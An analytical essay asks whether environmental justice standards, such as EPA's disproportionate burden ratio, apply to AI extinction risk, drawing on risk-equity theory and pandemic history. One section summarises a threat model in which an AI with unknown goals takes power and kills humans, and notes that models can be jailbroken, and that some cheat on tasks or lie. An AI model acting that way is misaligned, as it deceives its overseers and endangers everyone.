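# Do environmental justice standards apply to catastrophic AI risk that everyone shares?

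## What environmental justice demands and how AI could cause a global catastrophe

Environmental justice is a social movement, and a field of law and research that grew out of it, concerned with who lives near pollution and other environmental hazards, who profits from them and who decides where they go. It took shape in the United States around 1980, drew heavily on the civil rights movement, and later spread to disputes over mining, waste exports and climate change in other countries. Its usual cases are local, such as a landfill, refinery or chemical plant next to a neighborhood. If artificial intelligence (AI) caused human extinction, nobody would live far enough away to be safe. Whether standards developed for local hazards apply to that danger depends on what the standards require. One of the movement's first disputes already involved several different complaints.

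In the summer of 1978, truckers dumped about 30,000 gallons of fluid containing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along more than 200 miles of roadside in fourteen North Carolina counties. That December the state announced that it would buy private land in Warren County to bury the contaminated soil, and that public sentiment would not deter it. A public hearing on the plan followed two weeks later. The site was in Afton, a rural, mostly Black community in one of the state's poorest counties. In 1982 residents protested against the landfill for six weeks, and police made more than 500 arrests.

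The landfill was in Afton, but most of the people who gained from it lived elsewhere. Residents of the other thirteen counties got clean roadsides, and the state's taxpayers did not have to pay to detoxify the soil. Activists use the term "sacrifice zone" for a place whose people bear severe harm so that others can benefit.

### Three demands

Part of the complaint in Afton was that PCBs are dangerous and nobody should have to live beside a dump full of them. That complaint would have been just as valid in a rich white suburb. Another part was that the burden was unfairly distributed, since the waste came from fourteen counties and a poor Black community in one of them received all of it. The last part was that the state had settled on its plan before it heard from the residents, and had told them that their views would not change it.

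These correspond to three demands: protection for everyone, fair shares of burdens and benefits, and a say in decisions. They are easy to confuse because the state failed on all three in Warren County, but meeting one can leave the others unmet. If the state had chosen the site by lottery from all its counties, the shares would have been fairer in one sense, because every county would have faced the same odds, but the losing community would still have had a toxic dump. A perfectly sealed landfill would have protected Afton without giving its residents a say in the decision.

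All three demands appear in the movement's founding text, the United Church of Christ's *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). Delegates adopted the seventeen principles on October 27, 1991, at a Washington summit that the church's Commission for Racial Justice sponsored and about 1,100 people attended. Some principles are universal, meaning that one can check whether they are met without comparing groups. The fourth calls for "universal protection from nuclear testing" and from the production and disposal of toxic wastes, and the sixth demands an end to the production of all toxins and radioactive materials, wherever they end up. Other principles are comparative, such as the second, which requires public policy "free from any form of discrimination or bias", and the twelfth, which calls for fair access to resources. The seventh demands the right to take part in decisions "as equal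 partners" at every stage, from the first assessment of needs to enforcement.

Nuclear testing is the item on the list that most resembles a global AI catastrophe. Fallout from atmospheric tests drifts around the world, although people downwind of the test sites get far more of it, and the delegates wanted everyone protected from it. This supports only a limited conclusion, because the Principles are a manifesto that does not mention human extinction and has no method for weighing one principle against another. In the preamble, the delegates also speak for people of color in particular and protest "the poisoning of our communities and land". Still, people whom polluters had singled out asked for universal protection as well as equal treatment, so they probably objected to more than unequal shares of the harm.

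### Measuring a disproportionate burden

US agencies have developed ways to calculate whether environmental burdens are shared fairly. They did so in response to Executive Order 12898, which President Clinton issued in 1994. It directed every federal agency to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its work on minority and low-income populations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The two guidance documents most relevant here predate the revocation, but they remain useful because they explain in detail how an analyst would establish that a burden is disproportionate, meaning that a harm or risk falls more heavily on one group than on a stated comparison group.

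The Environmental Protection Agency's *Technical Guidance for Assessing Environmental Justice in Regulatory Analysis* (2024) describes five steps. The analyst identifies the sources of the hazard, describes the hazard, works out who it affects and why, compares those people with a comparison group, and tests whether the result holds when the assumptions change. In the fourth step, the analyst divides the rate of harm in the affected group by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of one means that the two groups bear the same risk, and a ratio above one means that the affected group bears more.

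Consider a town beside a plant. Reserve, Louisiana is a real example, with an elementary school and residential streets near a neoprene factory, now shut, whose operator drew a fine over waste violations, as Guillén (2026), in *Denka fined over waste violations at Louisiana plant*, reported. The following numbers are invented and describe no real place. Suppose that the town has 10,000 residents and that 30 of them develop a certain illness over ten years. The rest of the county has 100,000 residents, all of them far from the plant, and 100 of them develop the same illness in the same period. Then:

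- rate in the town: 30 ÷ 10,000 = 3 per 1,000
- rate in the rest of the county: 100 ÷ 100,000 = 1 per 1,000
- ratio: 3 ÷ 1 = 3

People in the town fall ill three times as often as everybody else. At the usual rate there would have been 10 cases instead of 30, so 20 cases need explaining. The ratio alone does not prove that the plant caused them, since the residents may also be older or poorer, or may live beside a highway.

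The result depends heavily on the comparison group. An analyst can compare poor households near the plant with better-off households near the plant or with poor households somewhere else, and the two comparisons answer different questions. A subtler problem arises if the analyst compares the town with the whole county, including the town itself. The county has 130 cases among 110,000 people, or about 1.2 per 1,000, so the ratio drops from 3 to about 2.5 even though nobody's health has changed. If the rest of the county had only 10,000 people and 10 cases, the same mistake would cut the ratio to 1.5. EPA warns against this where a hazard affects a large share of the population, because including the affected people in the comparison group shrinks the difference "by construction".

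The ratio also doesn't show how high the risk is. Three cases per million against one per million gives the same ratio as three per thousand against one per thousand, and the ratio is one wherever the hazard makes everyone equally ill. EPA therefore advises analysts to report absolute levels of risk beside the ratio. For example, the agency assessed 88 plants that use ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas. About 17.3 million people live within ten kilometers of these plants, and 36 percent of them are Hispanic or Latino, compared with 19 percent of the country. The ratio of these population shares is 1.9, which shows who lives near the plants but not what happens to them. The agency attributed the gap to seven plants in Puerto Rico. However, only 658,000 of the people live near those seven, and without them the Hispanic or Latino share is still about a third. The fifth step is meant to catch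 this kind of problem. Separately, the agency modeled the risk of cancer and judged it unacceptable for several communities, based on the level of risk rather than any ratio.

How large must the ratio be? Neither document contains a number. EPA separates a measurable difference, which analysts can establish, from a disproportionate one, which is a difference large enough that it may merit action and which decision-makers have to judge. The older document, CEQ's *Environmental Justice Guidance Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees environmental reviews of federal projects. It lists three factors for health effects:

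1. whether the effects are significant or above generally accepted norms;
2. whether the exposure of a minority population, low-income population or Indian tribe is significant and "appreciably exceeds" that of the general population or another suitable comparison group;
3. whether the group already suffers from cumulative or multiple exposures.

Only the second factor involves a comparison, and it requires the exposure to be significant as well as unequal. A trivial risk that falls entirely on one poor neighborhood would not qualify.

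A positive finding has modest consequences. Under the 1997 guidance, it gave the agency a reason to look harder at other sites, mitigation, monitoring and what the community wanted, but it did not stop a project. EPA says in a footnote that such a finding is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it to act on an environmental risk, because its legal powers to protect health do not depend on showing that some people are worse off than others. This matters a good deal for AI. CEQ has since withdrawn its guidance. According to a comment by the Conservation Law Foundation (2025), an environmental group, a White House memorandum of February 2025 also steered agencies away from considering cumulative effects and from inviting public comment that the law does not explicitly require. The change on cumulative effects weakens the test for fair shares, and the change on comments weakens the public's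 say.

### Three kinds of AI outcome

The phrase "AI risk" covers very different events, so applying environmental justice standards to AI requires specifying the hazard. Extinction means every human dies. A survivable catastrophe kills or ruins a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Non-catastrophic harm is local or limited, such as air pollution from a data center's generators or the loss of a job. This last kind looks much like the older environmental justice cases, but the first two need some explanation.

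In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) distinguish disasters that humanity can probably survive from one that it may not. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and advocate a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the survivable cases, AI is mostly a powerful tool. Terrorists might use it to design a biological weapon. A state might fear that a rival's AI will soon neutralize its nuclear deterrent, and attack before that happens. Rapid automation might wreck economies, and a government might use automated surveillance and policing to gain more control than any earlier dictatorship had.

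Their argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with how developers build it. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called weights, and the system's behavior emerges from these rather than from instructions that programmers write line by line. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to be sure what goals a system has, or edit them to install a chosen goal. Meanwhile, AI systems are getting better at long tasks, and so at pursuing whatever goals they have. If companies keep going, perhaps with AI doing much of the research, they may build a system that can permanently take power from humans and whose goals do not include human survival. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or it might use up what they need to live while doing something else.

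Each step can be disputed, and the most disputed is probably the claim that developers will not learn to control the goals of such systems in time. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend it. Their evidence is that developers have failed at easier problems. Users can trick current models into breaking their rules, and some models cheat on tasks or lie even though developers have tried to train them not to. These failures are a reason for worry, but predicting extinction from them requires a long extrapolation.

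Expert estimates vary widely, partly because experts are estimating different things. In the largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers over several rounds. The study lists the five most severe risks, and the table shows its estimate for the most probable of them alongside some older estimates cited in the study and in the paper by Scher and colleagues.

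| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030, no new AI safeguards | 21.5% |
| Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| "Many" experts, in the summary by Scher and colleagues | Human extinction from AI | None stated | Around 10% |
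| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None stated | 10–25% |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | If AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |

The first row looks the most alarming and needs the most careful reading. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, and a million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand worldwide. Most events of that size would fall well short of a survivable catastrophe as defined above, let alone extinction. The experts thought such harm was at least 10 percent likely for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical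 safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent. The study describes these figures as averages of personal judgments, not observed frequencies.

Estimates of extinction risk, the probability that AI kills every human, range from about 3 percent over the rest of the century to near certainty. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is at the upper end, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. That claim is conditional, so someone who doubts that companies will build superintelligence soon could accept it and still give a low estimate. Averaging these estimates would make no sense, but they do suggest that extinction risk is more than a philosopher's example and that many experts consider smaller disasters more likely, at least in the near term. The difference matters here because smaller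 disasters leave survivors, whom one can compare with the dead.

### Two arguments

The dispute over environmental justice and extinction rests on two short arguments. Both are reconstructions, because AI risk researchers and environmental justice researchers have seldom debated the question directly.

According to the first, an environmental injustice occurs when some people bear more of a hazard than others. If AI drives humanity extinct, everyone dies, including the executives of the companies that built it and the people who never used it, so no group bears more than any other. Running such a risk may be reckless, even monstrous, but it is not an environmental injustice, and calling it one confuses a danger to everyone with a wrong to particular people.

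The second argument is that a hazard can reach everyone and still be unjust, because some people impose it and gain from it while others mainly bear it. People can share exposure to a danger, meaning that it can reach them all, but differ in vulnerability, meaning how much harm a given exposure does to them. Some already suffer from AI's pollution or have lost work to AI. If things go well, some stand to become very rich, above all the owners of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable systems), while others can expect little. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and put most of the responsibility for reducing those risks on developers and governments.

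The first argument works only if environmental justice is entirely about fair shares, and both the complaints in Afton and the fourth of the 1991 Principles count against that. The second works only if the differences between people matter to the risk of extinction in particular. They would matter in a disaster with survivors, where wealth or a working hospital may determine who lives. Neither would save anyone from extinction, so the argument has to rest on what happens to people beforehand or on what they stood to gain from the gamble.

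## What the disproportionate burden test says when everyone is exposed

Extinction risk affects all of humanity. That leaves no comparison group to serve as the denominator of EPA's ratio, so the ratio cannot be calculated.

An analyst can still calculate a ratio by comparing humanity with itself, or by splitting humanity into groups, such as the residents of Afton and everybody else. If the chance of extinction is 3 percent, both calculations give 3 ÷ 3 = 1. Comparing humanity with itself is an extreme case of the overlap between groups that EPA warns about. Splitting humanity avoids that problem, but the ratio is still 1 because an event that kills everyone kills the same share of every group. The ratio is also 1 when comparing poor people with rich people, or people who have never used a computer with shareholders of frontier developers.

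The ratio would also be 1 if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, or 90 percent. In the invented town beside the plant, the analyst had to count cases of illness to find out whether the ratio was 3 or 1. Here the ratio follows from the definition of extinction, so the analyst doesn't need evidence to find it.

Age is a partial exception. If the chance of extinction is 0.05 percent every year, someone who would otherwise live another 70 years has about a 3.4 percent chance of dying this way, nearly 14 times the roughly 0.25 percent chance for someone with five years left. Poor countries tend to have younger populations than rich ones, so an analyst might find some disproportion between countries as well. These differences come entirely from how long people remain alive to face the risk, and everyone alive on the day of the event would have the same chance of dying.

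Guidance from CEQ and EPA suggests that the test was never meant to judge extinction risk, not that a ratio of one means the risk passes. Both agencies treat the level of a risk as a separate question from how evenly people share it. For example, if a utility pipes lead-contaminated water to every home in a county, the ratio between neighborhoods is one, but the residents still have a strong complaint against the utility.

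A defender of the risk could still make the weaker claim that a danger everyone shares is perhaps better than an equally large danger that falls on a few, because equality surely counts for something. That claim is harder to dismiss, and economists and decision analysts have worked on it for more than forty years.

### Three lotteries

Here are three ways to put ten people at risk. In the first, one named person dies for certain. In the second, each person has an independent 10 percent chance of dying. In the third, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten die together and a 90 percent chance that nobody dies. The expected number of deaths is one in every case.

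| Lottery | Each person's chance of death | Chance that all ten share one fate | Chance that all ten die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person dies | 100% for one, 0% for nine | 0% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 10% | About 35% | One in ten billion |
| Common risk | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Ex ante equality, meaning equality in people's chances before the outcome is known, holds in the second and third lotteries but fails badly in the first. Ex post equality, meaning equality in what actually happens to people, is stricter, and only the common risk guarantees it. The first lottery always ends with one person dead and nine alive. With independent risks, there is about a 35 percent chance that nobody dies, but in nearly all other cases some people die while others live.

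So the third lottery, which is a small-scale version of extinction, does best on equality in both senses. Few risky choices satisfy both so completely. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) found in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects* that the two aims are compatible more often when the only outcomes are life and death than in general, and a risk that everyone shares is probably the clearest example.

That a risk is shared equally doesn't mean anyone should choose it. *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) gives the example of four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots, so that exactly two passengers die, or let all four board, in which case the lifeboat has an even chance of sinking with everyone in it. Either way, each passenger has a 50 percent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths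 is two. Someone who wants above all to avoid a catastrophe will draw lots, someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate will let everyone board, and someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths will be indifferent.

Gajdos and colleagues add that people care how many others die with them. They construct pairs of choices that match in each person's risk and in the probability of each number of deaths, but differ in who might die alone. If dying alone is worse, extinction also does well by this measure, because nobody would die alone or have to go on living without the others. Yet most people would regard extinction as the worst of the possible outcomes, so either they are mistaken or equality is a poor guide to this kind of risk.

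### Why more equality can mean more catastrophe

The conflict between equality and avoiding catastrophe also appears with much smaller risks. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, gave the classic account in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). An example with only two people shows how the conflict works.

Suppose that the first person has a 20 percent chance of dying and the second has none. A policy could shift half of the risk, so that each has a 10 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2. However, the probabilities of the possible outcomes change:

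| Outcome | Risks of 0.2 and 0 | Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| One person dies | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Both die | 0 | 0.01 |

The equal split makes it slightly more likely that nobody dies, but it also creates a 1 percent chance that both people die. The same happens with other numbers. If the two independent risks are p and q, with p the larger, then shifting an amount t from the first person to the second changes the chance that both die from pq to (p − t)(q + t), which equals pq + t(p − q − t). That chance rises as long as t is smaller than the original gap between the risks, p − q.

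Now suppose that society judges such policies only by the number of deaths, and write u(0), u(1) and u(2) for how good it considers zero, one and two deaths. Preferring the equal split then means that

0.81 u(0) + 0.18 u(1) + 0.01 u(2) > 0.80 u(0) + 0.20 u(1),

which simplifies to u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2). The first death must count as a greater loss than the second. Catastrophe aversion is the opposite attitude, on which a second death is worse because it comes on top of another. Nobody can hold both views consistently, and Keeney showed that the conflict is general. Anyone who values outcomes only by the number of deaths and wants individual risks to be more equal has to be "risk prone" about that number, which means preferring a gamble between few deaths and many to a certain number in between.

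If we extend this to eight billion people, each death counts for less than the one before, so the last counts least. This is hard to accept for extinction, because the last deaths would also end the species, and people who worry about extinction usually think that makes those deaths matter more.

Keeney compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with independent risks of 1/N for everyone. With ten people, the independent risks give a 35 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two do. On his assumptions, someone who values equity should prefer the independent risks. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott tested this and reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) that a majority seemed to be averse to catastrophe instead, at least for choices of this kind. Later studies mostly contradict that finding. In *Attitudes Toward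 Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed work from psychology, behavioral economics and the decision sciences and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Even unanimous answers would be weak evidence of attitudes to extinction, because people who compare one death with two are not thinking about the end of humanity.

In the comparison that Hammerton and colleagues tested, if chance picks the unidentified victim fairly, everyone's risk is 1/N in both options, so moving to independent risks does not make chances more equal. The independent risks seem more equitable only because equity can count in this setup only through the number of deaths. If society may also care about unequal chances directly, the contradiction disappears and an ordinary trade-off remains. In the two-person case, society gets equal chances but accepts a 1 percent chance that both people die,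 and it can decide whether that is worth it. Gajdos and colleagues describe several later proposals that work this way, scoring the spread of individual risks and the number of deaths separately and then combining the scores.

### What the later replies change

Keeney also assumed that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) drop this assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In one of their examples, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A transfer then gives each of them a risk of 3/8. Depending on how the new risks are related, the chance that both die can rise to 3/8, stay at 1/8 or fall to zero. Making risks more equal can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe, lower it or leave it unchanged.

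The case of 0.2 and 0 is less favorable because the two people could never both die, so no transfer of risk can make that less likely. But a transfer need not make it more likely either. If a fair coin decides which of them faces the 20 percent risk, each has a 10 percent chance of dying, as in the equal split, and they still can't both die. Bernard and colleagues conclude that Keeney's conflict holds whenever the correlation between the two risks stays the same or rises, and that it can fail when the correlation falls far enough.

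This matters for AI because extinction risk has the highest possible correlation, since if one person dies in the event, everyone does. Bernard and colleagues prove that, for any given set of individual risks, maximum correlation produces the most catastrophic distribution of deaths. Extinction risk is therefore as catastrophic as possible even though it distributes deaths as equally as possible.

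However, Keeney's conflict concerns moving a given amount of risk from one person to another, and preventing extinction moves no risk to anybody. If better safeguards cut everyone's chance of dying from 10 percent to 5 percent, the ratio stays at one, the common disaster becomes half as likely, and nobody has to choose between equality and safety. Prevention may sometimes also improve fairness in other ways. Jones (2023), who uses climate change as her example, argues that policies to reduce global catastrophic risk can and should also produce more just outcomes.

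Fishburn and Sarin's *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (1991) instead brings groups back in. It distinguishes equity between individuals' risks, equity between groups' risks, equity in social outcomes, and dispersive equity, which concerns how deaths are distributed over groups. If two people die in a town with two neighborhoods of equal size, dispersive equity depends on whether both lived in the same neighborhood. This is closer to what worried the residents of Afton than a count of deaths is, but it doesn't help with extinction, in which every group loses all its members and so loses them in proportion to its size.

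*Fairness and Social Risk II* (1997) judges fairness by envy and considers benefits and risks together. Roughly, an arrangement is unfair if some people would rather have others' combination of benefit and risk than their own. Two people with the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe may have very different prospects if it doesn't happen, and the poorer one could reasonably envy the richer one. The arrangement as a whole can therefore be unfair even when the risk ratio is one.

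The economist Marc Fleurbaey makes the strongest case that a shared disaster is the lesser evil. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he first argues that equal chances are not enough. He imagines a change in the climate that will either help people at high latitudes and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. Both outcomes are far more unequal than the present and much worse overall, so the change is certain to do harm. But someone who looked only at people's prospects beforehand would call it harmless, because anyone might win or lose and nobody's prospects are worse on average.

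In his alternative, he first finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. When the outcome is unequal, this level is below the average because inequality is bad. He then takes the expected value of these levels.

The three lotteries show the effect if being alive counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and an outcome's score is the square of the average of these values' square roots, which penalizes inequality. The lottery in which one named person dies always leaves nine of ten people alive, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, below the average of 0.9. Independent risks score about 0.82, and the common risk scores 0.90 because everyone either lives or dies together, so neither outcome is unequal. Any other function of this type that penalizes inequality puts the lotteries in the same order.

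Fleurbaey reaches the same order for a hazard that threatens two people. If the expected number of deaths is the same, he gives the highest priority to reducing a hazard that is sure to kill one of them, less to reducing independent risks, and the least to reducing a hazard that kills both or neither. He admits that the last part is less intuitive, but argues that a common hazard has the best chance of killing nobody and calls the contrary feeling an "illusion".

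Fleurbaey thinks this illusion arises because people imagine that a catastrophe for one generation puts the existence of later ones at risk. His model excludes that possibility by assuming a fixed population, including future generations where they matter. This assumption may be fair for plane crashes or industrial accidents, but extinction would prevent later generations from existing. The worry he sets aside as a distraction is then correct, so his argument against catastrophe aversion does not apply to extinction. How much the loss of people who would otherwise have been born should count is a separate and very old dispute, but assuming a fixed population cannot settle it.

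Fleurbaey also discusses whether the population should include people who are already dead, which bears on the missing comparison group. If it does, aversion to inequality counts against risks that could leave people now alive worse off than their ancestors. He finds this less strange than it sounds, because ideas of sustainability have a similar effect, but he acknowledges that it is awkward to let the fortunes of the long dead influence decisions about the future. Leaving them out is also a problem, because the evaluation then depends on when someone makes it.

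Using earlier generations as a comparison group would change the test's result for extinction, because many of their members lived full lives, while the people AI killed would have had theirs cut short. The ratio of one therefore depends partly on who counts as "everyone". This argument is an inference that extends Fleurbaey's discussion, and US environmental guidance compares people who live at the same time.

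### Levelling down

Suppose that AI is about to kill everyone, and that a shelter could keep 10,000 people alive. The shelter would make the outcome about as unequal as possible, because the death rate would be 100 percent outside and zero inside, an infinite ratio. If equality were all that mattered, it would be right to sabotage the shelter.

The philosopher Derek Parfit developed the general form of this problem, known as the levelling-down objection, in his lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even when this harms the better off and helps nobody. In Parfit's example, someone who thinks it bad that some people can see and others cannot would have to find something good about blinding everyone. This seems absurd to many people, because they do not see how a change can be better in any way if it is better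 for nobody.

Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several. Sabotaging the shelter would make things more equal, but 10,000 people would die, and their lives matter vastly more. An egalitarian can likewise say that the common risk is the most equal of the three lotteries, which counts in its favor, but that other considerations may outweigh this.

Egalitarians can use this answer to avoid the practical conclusion, but they then have to say that the sabotage is good in one respect. Some accept this. Larry Temkin, for example, has argued that things can be good or bad without being good or bad for anyone. Many people think it is bad when a murderer prospers and dies content, even if his misery would have helped nobody, and equality might matter in the same way. Others avoid comparisons between people altogether. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the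 worse off its recipient is, can object to poverty without seeing any merit in making the rich poor.

Parfit also noticed that the objection works only against people who think inequality is bad in itself, and not against those who object to how it came about, for instance because an official treated some citizens as if they mattered less. The complaint in Warren County was largely of this second kind. Contaminating the other 99 counties as badly as Afton would have brought the ratio between Afton and the rest of the state to one, but it would hardly have satisfied the residents. The 1991 Principles also call for an end to the production of toxins, which can't be read as a request to distribute them equally. Environmental justice therefore gives little support to the idea that extinction risk is fair because it is equal. But to argue that the risk is wrong, the movement needs a reason that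 doesn't depend on comparing one group's burden with another's.

### A limit on the risk itself

An absolute threshold is a level of risk or harm that nobody may impose on anyone, even if everyone bears it equally. It needs no comparison group, and it gives no reason to sabotage the shelter, because killing 10,000 more people would not bring anyone's risk or harm below the threshold.

Environmental regulation already uses such limits. For cancer-causing air pollutants, EPA has long presumed that a lifetime cancer risk above about one in ten thousand for the most exposed person is unacceptable. The forecasters who put the risk of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent gave a figure about 300 times that limit. The two figures are not strictly comparable. EPA's limit is applied to particular industries, using measured emissions and toxicity studies, and covers a disease that people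 often survive. The 3 percent is a collective judgment about an event that has never happened. Still, the forecast would have to be about 300 times too high for the extinction risk to be at a level that EPA ordinarily tolerates from a factory.

Climate change is a closer parallel, since it too is a global danger that people have associated with extinction. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) says that activists talk about extinction constantly, while philosophers who write about climate justice rarely mention it. Some researchers on existential risk think climate change cannot kill everyone. Toby Ord, for instance, finds it hard to see how even 13°C of warming could do so directly. McLaughlin doubts that philosophers avoid the subject for this reason, partly because they were avoiding it long before such claims became prominent.

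His own explanation is how the debate works. Philosophers of climate justice deal with three burdens: the damage from warming, the work of cutting emissions and the work of adapting. They have argued mostly about how countries should share the last two. Those arguments depend on a limit to the damage, since nobody can divide up the work of cutting emissions without knowing how much to cut. The philosopher Simon Caney calls this limit the Just Target.

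Philosophers disagree about where to set the Just Target. A demanding view holds that warming must not worsen inequality within or between generations, while a more modest one holds that it must not deprive people of basic goods such as food, education and health care. Darrel Moellendorf's version, which McLaughlin says others generally regard as the least demanding, forbids warming that would set back the fight against global poverty. Even a world that met only Moellendorf's standard would be very far from extinction. McLaughlin thinks the most plausible explanation for why extinction never comes up is that every serious proposal already rules it out, but admits that this is hard to prove.

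If he is right, the climate justice literature seldom discusses extinction because people in the field assume that justice already covers it. Similarly, a building code that limits cracks in a wall need not separately forbid the wall to collapse. The lack of discussion is therefore no evidence that extinction lies outside environmental justice.

AI probably has a limit like the Just Target in one sense, since it is hard to imagine a theory of justice that would accept a transition to advanced AI that ends with everyone dead. But the Just Target is also tied to a quantity that scientists can measure, and governments have agreed on a figure, 1.5°C, which many philosophers simply adopted. AI appears to have no comparable figure. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable,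 but the commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds. The worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues advocate would amount to a common limit, but it is a proposal, and it would restrict what developers build without setting a maximum acceptable level of risk.

A numerical limit would also be harder to set for AI than it was for the climate. Temperature rises gradually, so a strict limit on ordinary damage leaves a wide margin before the worst outcomes. AI might cause little ordinary damage until a system takes control, in which case a limit on visible harm would leave no margin. The limit would have to apply to the probability of extinction, and experts disagree widely about that probability.

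A limit of zero would forbid far too much, because almost any large undertaking might contribute to extinction with some tiny probability. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in The New Institute's *What is hope to you?*, proposes a new international crime, "postericide", for conduct that puts humanity at risk of extinction, and would hold certain people liable for what large organizations such as corporations do. Prosecutors would not need to show that some groups were in more danger than others, but courts would face the same problem of deciding how much risk is too much before they could call the conduct criminal.

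McLaughlin's explanation does not apply to AI, because AI has no agreed limit. Philosophers of climate justice can discuss fair shares without discussing extinction because they already assume a limit that excludes it. People who discuss only how to share AI's jobs, profits and pollution cannot make the same assumption. An AI policy could share all three fairly and still carry a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and it would pass the disproportionate burden test because the ratio would be one.

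Agreement alone would not be enough either. McLaughlin argues that the world has already failed to meet every version of the Just Target, because warming beyond each of them is now unavoidable, so he thinks theorists of climate justice should start discussing extinction after all. He considers whether extinction might be wrong because it would destroy something valuable in humanity as a whole, or because expecting it would make people's lives less meaningful now. He doubts both explanations, the first partly because it treats humanity as undifferentiated, when much of climate justice concerns what some people have done to others. He thinks the most promising use of the idea is in deciding which forms of protest are permissible once governments have failed to act, though he worries that talk of extinction could become a "blank cheque" for militants.

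A limit on AI risk would also make comparisons necessary again. Suppose governments set the limit at one in ten thousand, and ten companies each ran an independent risk of that size. Together they would expose everyone to a risk of about one in a thousand, ten times the limit. Governments would then have to decide how much of the permitted risk each company may run and for whose benefit, much as climate negotiators divide the remaining emissions among countries.

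## Who would suffer most in a catastrophe that reaches everyone

The influenza pandemic of 1918 spread to almost every inhabited part of the world, but it was far deadlier in some places than in others. *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923* gives estimates of excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. The estimate for Denmark is 0.2 percent of the population, and the estimate for India is 4.39 percent, about 22 times as high. Rates also varied within countries, from 0.26 percent in Michigan to 1 percent in Colorado, and from 2.1 percent in Burma, then a province of British India, to 7.8 percent in the Central Provinces and Berar.

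Unless a disaster kills everyone, death rates can differ widely between groups, even when the hazard reaches everyone, because people differ in vulnerability. A malnourished person with influenza in a crowded house far from a doctor is more likely to die than a well-fed person with influenza who has a nurse. *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* lists poor medical care, weak public health services, housing, population density, nutrition and other illnesses as possible reasons for the high death rates in poor countries during the 1918 pandemic, though the causes are not entirely certain.

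Exposure and vulnerability are hard to separate in practice. *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City* reports that between 6.0 and 20.4 percent of Europeans and better-off Asians in Singapore fell ill in 1918, a lower rate than among poorer residents. Richer and poorer residents were both exposed, in the sense that the virus could reach them, but money probably helped people avoid infection as well as survive it.

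### Smog and lifeboats

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave the best-known argument that modern dangers make such differences fade. In *Logic of Wealth and Risk Distribution* (1986), the first chapter of *Risk Society*, he summed it up as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Rich people can move away from a factory or pay for cleaner food, but they breathe the same air as their neighbors and drink from the same water supply. Pollution also tends to come back to those who profit from it, which Beck called the boomerang effect. For instance, rich countries that moved hazardous industries abroad got the pesticides back in imported fruit, cocoa and tea. His extreme case was nuclear war, which would destroy the attacker too and turn the Earth into an "ejector seat" for rich and poor alike.

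Beck knew that the slogan left something out. In the same chapter, he writes that wealth collects at the top of society and risk at the bottom, and he discusses the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. He thought it was no coincidence that companies put such plants in poor countries. But he believed that people would have fewer private ways to escape as hazards grew, so in the long run the shared danger would matter more than the differences in risk between rich and poor.

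Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, collected the objections to Beck's argument. Rich and powerful people can still buy their way out of many dangers that poor people cannot escape. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans, many poor residents, most of them Black, had no transport out of the city. Mythen thinks that risks seldom return to harm the people who produce them, contrary to Beck's "boomerang effect", and quotes another critic, Scott, who answered that smog is hierarchical too whenever some places are "less smoggy than others".

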